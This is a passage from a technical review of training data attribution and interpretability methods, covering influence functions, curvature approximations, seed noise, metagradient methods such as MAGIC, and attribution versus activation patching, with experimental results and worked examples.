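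*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) examined a much wider range of networks and datasets. Influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks such as LeNet, an early convolutional network, but often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Estimates on ImageNet were highly imprecise. Accuracy also depended on weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the method of approximating the inverse Hessian and the test example.

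Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues later re-examined the experiments and the measures used to validate them in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023). According to Hong and colleagues' summary of that work, part of the apparent fragility came from the design of the evaluation. Bae and colleagues also found poor agreement with retraining from scratch, but agreement was no better for LeNet than for the deeper networks they tried. In a separate experiment, they found no strong relationship between depth and the sources of disagreement.

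### Five differences between the estimate and retraining

To measure the five parts of the disagreement described earlier, Bae and colleagues trained a series of networks, each a step closer to what the influence function computes. Suppose the original network trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and ended at parameters θˢ. For each deleted example, they did the following:

1. Retrain without it from the original starting parameters, for 1,500 epochs.
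2. Continue from θˢ without it, for 500 epochs.
3. Do the same with an added penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖², on moving away from θˢ.
4. Keep that penalty, but replace the training loss with a penalty on changing the network's predictions.
5. Replace the network with its linear approximation at θˢ, and the loss with a quadratic one.
6. Compute the influence estimate with LiSSA.

Each of the five parts is the difference between two neighbouring steps. The table gives the size of each part as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. Sizes are comparable only within a column, because the scale of the outputs differs between columns.

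| Part | Steps compared | Small network, clothing images | LeNet, digits | ResNet-20, digits | Small transformer, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | 1 and 2 | 2.968 | 7.434 | 4.433 | 57.926 |
| Proximity gap | 2 and 3 | 0.385 | 5.393 | 4.061 | 30.756 |
| Non-convergence gap | 3 and 4 | 0.408 | 3.748 | 4.940 | 61.675 |
| Linearisation error | 4 and 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.002 |
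| Solver error | 5 and 6 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 3.316 |

For logistic regression, all five parts were zero to three decimal places.

The warm-start gap exists because a large network has many minima, and the one it reaches depends on where training starts. For example, a model might have two parameters and two training examples, one requiring θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 and the other θ₁ = 2. Training on both ends at (2, 0). Without the second example, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), but gradient descent from (2, 0) doesn't move, because those parameters still fit the remaining example perfectly. The influence estimate is also zero, since the deleted example has no gradient at (2, 0), so it correctly predicts the result of continued training but not of retraining from scratch.

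The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as the penalty in step 3. Increasing λ reduces the linearisation and solver errors but widens this gap, so the calculation more accurately estimates a quantity that is further from the effect of retraining without the penalty.

The non-convergence gap comes from extra training. The experiment probably made it larger by giving the retrained networks 50 percent more training than the original network. Retraining for the original number of epochs would have kept the extra training out of the comparison.

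Bae and colleagues also used a better control. They continued training twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and compared influence estimates with the difference between the two runs. On four datasets, the correlation was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they only continued training without the example. This is good evidence that influence functions detect real effects of removing data, and that extra training had hidden some of them.

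The tiny linearisation errors are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear. Deleting one example changes the outputs very little in step 4, so any reasonable estimate of that change will have a small absolute error. An error of 0.001 would still be serious if the change itself were 0.002. Correlations are more informative here because they measure how well the estimates track differences between examples.

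### The question that influence functions answer

Bae and colleagues call the result of step 4 the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ D(yᵢ, yᵢˢ) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

with ε = 1/N. Here yᵢ is the network's prediction for training example i with parameters θ, and yᵢˢ is its prediction with the trained parameters θˢ. D is a Bregman divergence: the loss at the new prediction minus the value given by a tangent line at the old one. For a squared-error loss of ½(y − t)², where t is the correct answer, D is simply ½(yᵢ − yᵢˢ)².

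The first term discourages changes to the predictions, the second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to θˢ. The PBRF describes how a trained network would change if its loss on z were raised while everything else changed as little as possible. The trained parameters are optimal for this objective when ε is 0, even if training stopped early.

The table gives the correlations between influence estimates and three references for five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The correlations are Pearson unless marked otherwise.

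| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF | PBRF (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions per network, a Pearson correlation must be at least about 0.44 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. Seven of the ten correlations with retraining are smaller than that. Another table in the same paper gives −0.10 instead of −0.55 for the first network, so the individual retraining figures are not worth interpreting. The correlations with the PBRF are much higher throughout.

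Influence estimates agree with the PBRF partly by design. Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF by working out what the influence formula approximates. The researcher also chooses λ, and a large enough λ keeps the parameter changes so small that a linear approximation has to be accurate. But the comparison still uses the real, nonlinear network, so the two could have disagreed. For LeNet, the Spearman correlation was 0.52, so influence estimates can rank examples quite wrongly even when compared with the PBRF.

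Finding wrong labels doesn't require knowing what retraining would do, so for purposes like this it matters little that the reference is the PBRF instead. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the images in a small MNIST training set and ranked the images by self-influence, the estimated effect of removing an example on its own loss. Ranking by the PBRF put more than 80 percent of the wrong labels in the top fifth, and influence functions did about as well. In a similar earlier experiment on spam emails, Koh and Liang repaired the dataset faster by checking emails in order of self-influence than by checking those with the highest training loss.

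Other purposes depend on retraining. For example, a publisher might ask whether a model could still summarise a novel if it had not been trained on it. This question is about a model trained without the novel, whereas the PBRF describes a small edit to a model that was trained on it.

Using the PBRF as the reference instead of retraining therefore changes what counts as success for anyone who wants to predict the results of retraining. The PBRF is useful for checking the calculation, because a poor match with it can't be due to a different starting point or extra training. A claim about how a model would have turned out without some data needs evidence from models trained without that data.

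### What better curvature estimates buy

Some of that evidence comes from the LDS, which uses models retrained on random subsets of the data. Hong and colleagues used it to find out whether a more accurate Hessian improves influence scores. They compared the full Hessian with four approximations, each of which simplifies the previous one:

- The Gauss-Newton Hessian leaves out the network's own curvature.
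- The block-diagonal version also ignores interactions between layers.
- EK-FAC also restricts the directions of curvature within a layer to combinations of two sets, one from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It measures the curvature along each combined direction.
- K-FAC uses the same directions, but estimates the curvatures by assuming that the inputs and gradients are independent.

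For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while K-FAC needs two matrices with a million entries each.

In small networks trained on images of digits, less accurate approximations generally had lower LDS. The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total approximation error and the total fall in LDS in an eight-layer network.

| Simplification | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
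|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

After 10 epochs, switching to Gauss-Newton caused only 4 percent of the error but 72 percent of the fall in LDS. Matching the Hessian closely on average is evidently not enough, because some parts of it affect attribution far more than others. The part that Gauss-Newton drops depends on how wrong the network's predictions are, so the switch mattered much less after 1,000 epochs. These percentages are shares of a gap that narrowed during training, so a large share late in training can still be a small fall in LDS.

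Wang and colleagues found larger practical gains with ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC estimate and corrects it with repeated Hessian-vector products. It uses EK-FAC to rescale the directions so that the corrections converge quickly, usually in fewer than 200 iterations, whereas the plain iteration behind LiSSA can take thousands. ASTRA raised the LDS in almost all of their settings, which included a fine-tuned GPT-2. The gain was largest for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where ASTRA scores averaged over several models reached an LDS of 0.6, against 0.25 for EK-FAC, though part of that difference may come from the averaging.

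Their analysis also explains why stopping the plain iteration early can be harmful. Stopping after J steps of size α has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With 1,000 steps of size 0.01, this adds 0.1, which hardly matters in a direction with a curvature of 10. But with no other damping, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 should have a multiplier of 1,000 and instead gets one of about 10. The LDS fell considerably when Wang and colleagues restricted the calculation to directions of high curvature, so the low-curvature directions that early stopping suppresses are important for the LDS.

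This seems to conflict with the small solver errors that Bae and colleagues measured. But they ran LiSSA for 5,000 or 10,000 steps and averaged five repeats, with enough damping to make the problem easier. Their result shows that a careful solver can make this error small, but not that the same is true of approximations that use less compute, such as K-FAC.

Influence functions can reach an LDS of 0.5 or 0.6 even though their correlations for single deletions are near zero. This could be because the LDS test removes half of the data instead of one example and averages the outputs of several training runs. Influence functions can evidently predict some effects of retraining from scratch, even when they don't match the result of a single retraining run with one example removed.

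### Withholding grammar and facts from a language model

These tests don't check whether the highest-scoring texts are about the right thing. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by choosing a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removing every training sentence that their filters identified as containing it. They trained one language model on all the text and another on the filtered text, then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences are the likely source of the first model's success on those questions, so influence scores should rank those sentences highly.

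The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammatical question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one. A training sentence's main score was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The last column of the table gives the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the property, for the best of three methods.

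| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy, filtered text | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% |
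| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland / another country | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC performed best on all four grammatical properties, but TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, was slightly better on facts. A method with no curvature correction performed worst throughout. This fits the finding that better curvature estimates help, although the test measures something different from LDS.

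Sindlinger and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. It found sentences with reflexive pronouns perfectly, matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the other properties. The perfect score is unsurprising because the two sentences in each pair differ mainly in the pronoun, but it shows that an influence function can miss sentences that a keyword search finds easily.

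Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. For the sentence about the boy who hurt himself, a training sentence about a boy who hurt his knee could help the model connect the pronoun with the boy. In the Wikipedia experiment, 66 percent of the top ten K-FAC results for facts mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19 percent mentioned both. The scoring counted only sentences with both names as correct. But for less common names, the filter had also removed sentences with only one of the names, so some of the apparent misses were among the sentences whose removal may have made the model forget the fact.

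Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length after the curvature correction, to stop a few very large gradients from dominating, so the scores are not quite first-order estimates. The scaling discards information about how strongly each sentence affects the model. The experiment therefore tests whether influence methods retrieve relevant text, not whether they predict the size of an effect. The scaling also favours very short sentences, and 22 percent of the top results for facts were fragments without a main verb, such as a place and a date.

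The filtered models lost 52 facts that the full models got right in the Common Corpus experiment and 261 in the Wikipedia one, but their overall accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points. They must therefore have got about 30 and 160 other facts right that the full models got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing a name such as Warsaw also removes a tempting wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Chance could also account for some of the changes, since the full and filtered models saw their training text in different orders and each experiment used a single random seed. If a filtered model missed a fact by chance, removing sentences didn't cause the error, so no attribution method could identify sentences that did.

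## Random training runs and gradients through the training process

A neural network's final parameters depend on the random seed as well as the training data. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and it determines both the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Changing the seed can change an output more than removing a training example does. When that happens, a single retraining run with a new seed reveals almost nothing about the example's effect, and even a perfect influence estimate would not match the run's result.

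### How much noise a new seed adds

Suppose that removing an example raises a test loss by 0.01 on average, and that the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds. The difference in loss between one run with the example and one run without it then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, fourteen times the effect. Averaging 200 runs of each kind would reduce this standard deviation to the size of the effect, and averaging 800 of each would reduce it to half that size.

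Ilyas and Engstrom split the squared error of a prediction into two parts. If f is the output after retraining and f̂ is the prediction, the average over seeds is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

The first term is the reducible error, which is zero when the prediction equals the average output. The second is the irreducible error, the variance between seeds, which no attribution method can lower. In the example, the irreducible error is 0.1² = 0.01. Ignoring the removal and predicting the old average adds a reducible error of only 0.01² = 0.0001. The expected squared error is therefore 0.0100 for the perfect prediction and 0.0101 for the one that ignores the removal.

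In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this noise on datasets small enough that they could leave out each example in turn. They trained ten networks with and without each example, took the last five saved versions of each network, and ran a t-test for every pair of training and test images. The table gives the average p-values.

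| Training data | Starting parameters vary | Data order varies |
|---|---|---|
| 150 images of three digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | 0.692 | 0.487 |

If no example had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values that average 0.5, so 0.692 is suspiciously high, possibly because the runs with and without an example shared their starting parameters, which makes their outputs more alike than the test assumes. The comparison between columns is more informative than the individual numbers, and it suggests that the starting parameters add more noise than the data order. Nguyen and colleagues found a few pairs with consistent effects, and they advise trusting attribution scores only for such pairs. That advice makes sense for anyone who can do only a few retraining runs, but the other pairs can also be tested by averaging many runs or removing the randomness.

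### Predicting the distribution of outcomes

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. An attribution method then has to predict how removing an example changes that distribution, rather than the result of any one run.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. With single runs, the correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects was close to zero. It rose as they averaged over more seeds, approaching 0.9 with hundreds. The original and retrained networks used unrelated seeds, so the correlation did not depend on matching seeds between runs. They conclude that leave-one-out effects are noisy but contain a real signal. Some of the near-zero correlations between influence functions and retraining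 from scratch may therefore have come from too few runs. But averaging quickly becomes impractical for larger datasets, where each example usually matters less. If an effect is ten times smaller and the noise is the same, detecting it takes a hundred times as many runs.

Removing data can also change how much the outputs vary between seeds without changing their average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed random subsets of the training data and ranked the subsets by how much the average output moved and by how much its variance changed. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8 percent for the concrete network and 11 percent for a network trained on digits, about what chance would produce. An LDS computed from average outputs doesn't test whether a method can predict these changes in variance. In the same paper's tests, only differentiating through the whole training run predicted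 them well.

### Asking about one training run

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the randomness instead, in a setting they call single-model attribution. They fix the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice. They delete an example by setting its weight to zero, which leaves all the other examples in their original batches. Retraining then gives the same result every time, so the irreducible error is zero and a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

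Whether to measure the average effect over seeds or the effect in a single run depends on the question. A company deciding whether to license a dataset for its next model needs the average, because it doesn't yet know which run it will get. Someone who wants to know why a particular released model repeats a false claim needs to know what would have happened in that run if a text had been missing and every random choice had stayed the same. Averaging perfect single-run predictions over many seeds would give the average effect, but the effect in one run can't be worked out from the average.

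### Working backwards through every update

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, computes a metagradient, the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training. The choice here is the list of weights on the training examples. Training consists of a sequence of updates, each of which takes the current state (the parameters and anything else the optimiser keeps track of) and produces the next one. MAGIC goes through them in reverse:

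1. Compute the slope of the output with respect to the final state.
2. For the last update, use the chain rule to find how each example's weight in that update affected the output.
3. Compute the slope of the output with respect to the state before that update.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every earlier update, and add up each example's contributions.

Suppose the model is a single number θ that starts at 0, the loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)², and the learning rate is 0.5. The first update uses z = 2 and moves θ to 1. The second uses z = 4 and moves θ to 2.5. If the output is the final θ, its slope with respect to the second example's weight is 1.5, the full size of that example's update. The first example moved θ by 1, but the second update always moves θ halfway to 4, which halves that change, so the slope with respect to the first example's weight is 0.5.

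Training without the first example ends at θ = 2, and training without the second ends at θ = 1, exactly as these slopes predict. Without both, θ stays at 0, which is 2.5 lower than when training on both, but the slopes predict a drop of 2. An exact gradient can therefore still give the wrong answer when more examples are removed.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the general formula for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest common optimiser. If an example z takes part in update s, removing it from that update changes the test loss by approximately

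ηₛ ∇L(z_test, θ_T)ᵀ P ∇L(z, θₛ),

where ηₛ is the learning rate, θₛ the parameters at that point and θ_T the final parameters. P is the product of the matrices I − ηH for all the later updates, where H is the Hessian of the loss on each update's batch. It describes how later training shrinks, enlarges or redirects the original change. In the toy example, P is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Backpropagating through training requires the state before every update, and storing all these states takes too much space. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that a naive version needs terabytes even for a network trained on handwritten digits. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training. It divides the run into k segments, then divides each segment again when it reaches that segment. With 10,000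 updates and k = 10, it keeps about 40 states at a time and runs training about five times. The reruns must reproduce the original run exactly, so REPLAY needs the same fixed randomness that single-model attribution assumes.

### Why training has to be smooth

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. The researchers traced this to a lack of smoothness. In a smooth training procedure, doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect on the output. Without smoothness, the slope of the output with respect to the example's weight can vary greatly between nearby values of that weight.

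Their test for smoothness compares three training runs, one on the original data, one with a small random change to the data, and one with twice that change. They check whether each parameter moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, giving more weight to parameters that move a lot. They improved the smoothness of ResNet-9, an image classifier, by widening the network, scaling down its final output and moving the normalisation layers ahead of the activation functions. These changes slightly reduced accuracy.

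Adam and AdamW, the usual optimisers for language models, need their own modification because they divide by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. Adding a small constant inside the root avoids this, but the constant has to be chosen carefully. In a short test on an 86-million-parameter language model, Lee and colleagues got non-finite scores with a constant of 0 and an LDS of 0.96 with 10⁻⁶. With 10⁻⁴, the model no longer learned the arithmetic they wanted to study.

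Ilyas and Engstrom's simpler fix is to start the calculation a few hundred updates into training, but the scores then leave out the effect of any data used before that point. Either way, MAGIC can't be applied to an arbitrary finished model, because the developer has to choose a smooth training procedure and make the run reproducible before training starts.

### Results with an exact gradient

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random groups of training examples, retrained with the same seed and computed the LDS. Chen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the first study, later repeated the test with 300 retrained models per setting. The first two rows of the table come from Ilyas and Engstrom, and the others come from Chen and colleagues.

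| Training run | Data removed | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2B, instruction tuning | 1% | 0.97 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, average of ten seeds | 1% | 0.91 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, average of ten seeds | 5% | 0.78 |
| 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on short stories | 1% | 0.995 |
| 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on short stories | 5% | 0.996 |

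The better of two earlier methods, TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC, scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10. Neither did better than random guessing on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes correctly, whereas the other methods' predictions were the wrong order of magnitude.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, which are designed to predict the average over seeds. Even a perfect prediction of that average could score poorly against a single fixed run. The gap between 0.25 and 0.96 is therefore due partly to MAGIC's more accurate gradient and partly to the use of a single fixed run as the reference, which favors MAGIC.

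The high scores are still strong evidence that linearisation can be accurate. MAGIC extrapolates linearly, as other influence estimates do, but from an exact gradient, and it predicts almost perfectly the effect of removing 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In these training runs, at least, the outputs are close to linear in the data weights for removals of that size, so the poor results of earlier methods don't rule out linear prediction for deep networks.

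However, Ilyas and Engstrom found that the attributions became less accurate as they removed more of the data, up to 20 percent, because the slopes change with distance from the starting point. The fall was clear for the image classifier in the table but absent for the fine-tuned language model, which started from trained parameters and saw only 2,048 examples. All these tests removed random groups, and a deliberately chosen 1 percent, such as every photograph of one kind of aeroplane, could change the network more.

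### Long training runs

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on language models that they trained from scratch on equal amounts of web text and artificial arithmetic problems. They scored blocks of 512 tokens by their effect on problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that the models never saw in training.

The gradient grew over the full run of the 86-million-parameter model until many scores were no longer finite. Growth of 0.4 percent per step compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵² over 30,518 steps, while the largest number standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 3 × 10³⁸. In the SGD formula, this happens when the product P keeps enlarging a change.

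Lee and colleagues then capped the size of the gradient at every backward step. This made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure rests on 12 retrained subsets, too few to distinguish it from zero or to rule out a moderate correlation. Capping also changes the gradient, so the low LDS values could come from a wrong gradient as well as from extrapolation. But the scale of the gradient growth suggests that any straight-line prediction would fail, because a linear approximation in which a tiny early change grows by a factor of 10⁵² must stop being valid long before the end of training.

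Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from four saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained for another 100 steps from each and attributed only those steps. At each checkpoint they removed 48 random subsets, each with 1 percent of the blocks.

| Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range over eight problems |
|---|---|---|
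| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

The score was lowest when the model was just beginning to solve the problems. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per update, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Smaller batches also lowered the score, but the runs that used them had more steps, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The safe window length therefore has to be checked for each training procedure. Texts that the model was trained on only before the window also get no score.

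Even accurate scores applied only to the run they came from. When Lee and colleagues changed the batch size, optimiser or damping but kept the same blocks, the rank correlations between the scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. The correlations between seeds ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. One run's ranking of individual blocks is therefore almost no help in choosing data for a new run.

This is compatible with the results of Mlodozeniec and colleagues. If the true correlation between two seeds is 0.05, the averaging formula given earlier implies a correlation of 0.84 between two averages of 100 runs each. But the measured correlations are so close to zero that the seeds may not share a ranking that averaging could recover.

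Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts were two to three times as common among the most helpful 5 percent of blocks as in the data overall, and the same was true in other runs. They were almost as common among the most harmful 5 percent, so the scores identified types of data that affect the model strongly rather than types that help it.

To measure the overall benefit, Lee and colleagues deleted each type entirely and trained for eight passes through the remaining data. Models trained without worked examples solved none of the 200 problems, compared with an average of 148 after deleting random blocks. Deleting the arithmetic facts reduced the average to 126. The four arithmetic types ranked in the same order by the effect of deleting them as they did among the most helpful blocks, but two rankings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of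 matching at random. The worked examples also used the same format as the test, so deleting them may have removed the format as well as the skill.

### Optimiser, learning rate and distance from the end

Deng and colleagues divide the errors of methods that follow the training run into three kinds:

- Configuration errors occur when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that took place.
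- Algorithm errors come from approximations, mainly the first-order Taylor expansion.
- System errors come from rounding and from graphics processors that don't give identical results each time. They were comparatively small.

The largest configuration error came from using the SGD formula for models trained with AdamW, as many methods do. AdamW adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries information from earlier gradients into later updates. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared both formulas with exact retraining, in which they removed an example from a single update and repeated the rest of the run. The table gives Spearman correlations for the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

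| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
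| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula was better in every row but still poor at high learning rates. For the convolutional network at 10⁻³, it raised the correlation sixfold, but only to 0.09. Lower learning rates helped because each update moves the parameters less, which keeps them closer to where the linear approximation holds. However, lower learning rates also slow training.

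Errors also accumulate with every later update. Scores were much more accurate for examples used near the end of training than for those used near the beginning, and for the last few steps the rankings within a batch were almost perfect at every learning rate. Lee and colleagues' accuracy also fell over longer windows, which fits this pattern. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the Taylor expansion. But they build on a version of the SGD calculation that also approximates the Hessian, so some of that error may come from an inaccurate gradient.

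They also derived a formula that estimates the error of each score without retraining. The estimate grows with the learning rate and with the square of the predicted change in the parameters, and its Spearman correlation with the actual error size was between 0.83 and 0.89. Users can use it to spot unreliable scores, but examples with large effects will tend to have large errors anyway, so a high estimate doesn't necessarily mean that a score is wrong by a large percentage.

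For choosing data during training, they suggest scoring a batch of candidate examples at each update by their predicted effect K updates later, then training on the best ones. A larger K accounts for more of the later training but accumulates more error. For a small network trained on digits, the best of the four values they tried was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. They recommend using the formula for the actual optimiser and choosing K together with the learning rate. In four experiments, scores with a small K did at least as well as scores from a complete earlier run, though they expect complete runs to remain competitive when training is short or the learning rate is low.

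### Approximations that need less computation

TracIn, one of the oldest methods that follow training, leaves out the product P. It multiplies the gradient of the training example by the gradient of the test example at several saved checkpoints, then adds up or averages the results. In the toy example, doing this at every update would give the first example a score of 1 instead of 0.5, because TracIn ignores how the second update alters the first example's effect. The method needs no Hessians and no backward pass through training, and it can score many outputs from the same checkpoints.

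Lee and colleagues tried a similar product of gradients at a single checkpoint. Its LDS was 0.21 and 0.13 in two windows of the larger model and between −0.08 and 0.10 in four windows of the smaller one, far below MAGIC's on the same subsets. TracIn might do better because it uses several checkpoints, but the result shows that ignoring later updates can lose a lot of information.

SOURCE, a 2024 method, keeps an approximate version of P. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each one. This puts it between influence functions, which use only the end of training, and MAGIC, which uses every update. It doesn't need a separate pass through training for every output, but it must estimate the curvature in each segment. Lee and colleagues tried to include it in their comparison but stopped when the first segment exceeded their 24-hour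 limit.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that influence functions are a limiting case of differentiating through the training run. If SGD settles into a minimum with a suitably decreasing learning rate, and some further conditions hold, the exact derivative approaches the influence-function formula, except possibly in directions where the loss is completely flat. In the concrete experiment, the correlation between the two sets of predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. This supports using influence functions for models near the end of a long run, without assuming that the loss has only one minimum.

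The sketching methods of Chen and colleagues reduce the number of exact calculations needed for many outputs, but lose considerable accuracy. Exact scores for 500 CIFAR-10 test images required 500 backward passes through training and reached an LDS of 0.91 when they removed 1 percent of the data. Their method SPELL reached 0.34 with 50 well-chosen combinations of outputs and 0.45 with 100. Using 50 individual images instead of combinations gave 0.22. Each combination also needs an extra forward calculation through training.

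A second method, MAGE, is meant to reproduce the scores themselves. With 100 combinations, its relative error over the whole table of scores was only 16 percent, but its LDS was 0.34, lower than SPELL's. The total error depends mostly on the test images with the largest scores, while the LDS gives every test image the same weight.

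## Comparing attribution patching with activation patching

Tests on model components avoid most of the noise in tests on training data because the trained network is fixed. If attribution patching and activation patching use the same prompts, patching direction and output, any disagreement between them is due to linearisation error.

### Two procedures for one pair of prompts

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduces the estimate with two prompts that differ in one name. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. The output is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", where a logit is the score a model gives a token before the softmax turns scores into probabilities.

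Activation patching measures how far each component moves the corrupted run towards the clean answer:

1. Run the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one head's output replaced by its clean value. The change in the logit difference is that head's exact effect.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other component.

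Attribution patching needs no patched runs:

1. Run the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save every activation.
3. Run a backward pass from the corrupted prompt's logit difference and save the slope for every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply each difference by its slope and add up the products.

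Suppose a head outputs two numbers, (1, 2) on the corrupted prompt and (3, 1) on the clean one. If the slopes of the logit difference with respect to these numbers are 0.5 and −0.2, the estimated increase in the logit difference from patching the head is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2.

Nanda compares the compute the two methods need on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, since a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the important heads.

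The estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head is the sum over positions, so the same three passes give results at every level of detail. Exact effects are not additive in general.

### Small and large components

Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later parts read from that total after normalisation. Nanda argues that a linear estimate should work when a patch changes only a small part of the total. One attention head's output is usually a small part, whereas patching the residual stream replaces the whole total at that position.

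The results on GPT-2 Small mostly fit this argument. Attribution patching approximated activation patching poorly for the residual stream but well for head outputs, queries, keys, values and most whole layers. The exception was the first layer of neurons (MLP layer). Nanda suggests that this layer mainly helps encode which token is present. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so a point halfway between two of them may not represent anything the rest of the network can use.

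Zhang and Wang later measured the errors in several models. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the exact effect.

| Component | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Neurons, patched after the activation function | 4.3% | – | – |
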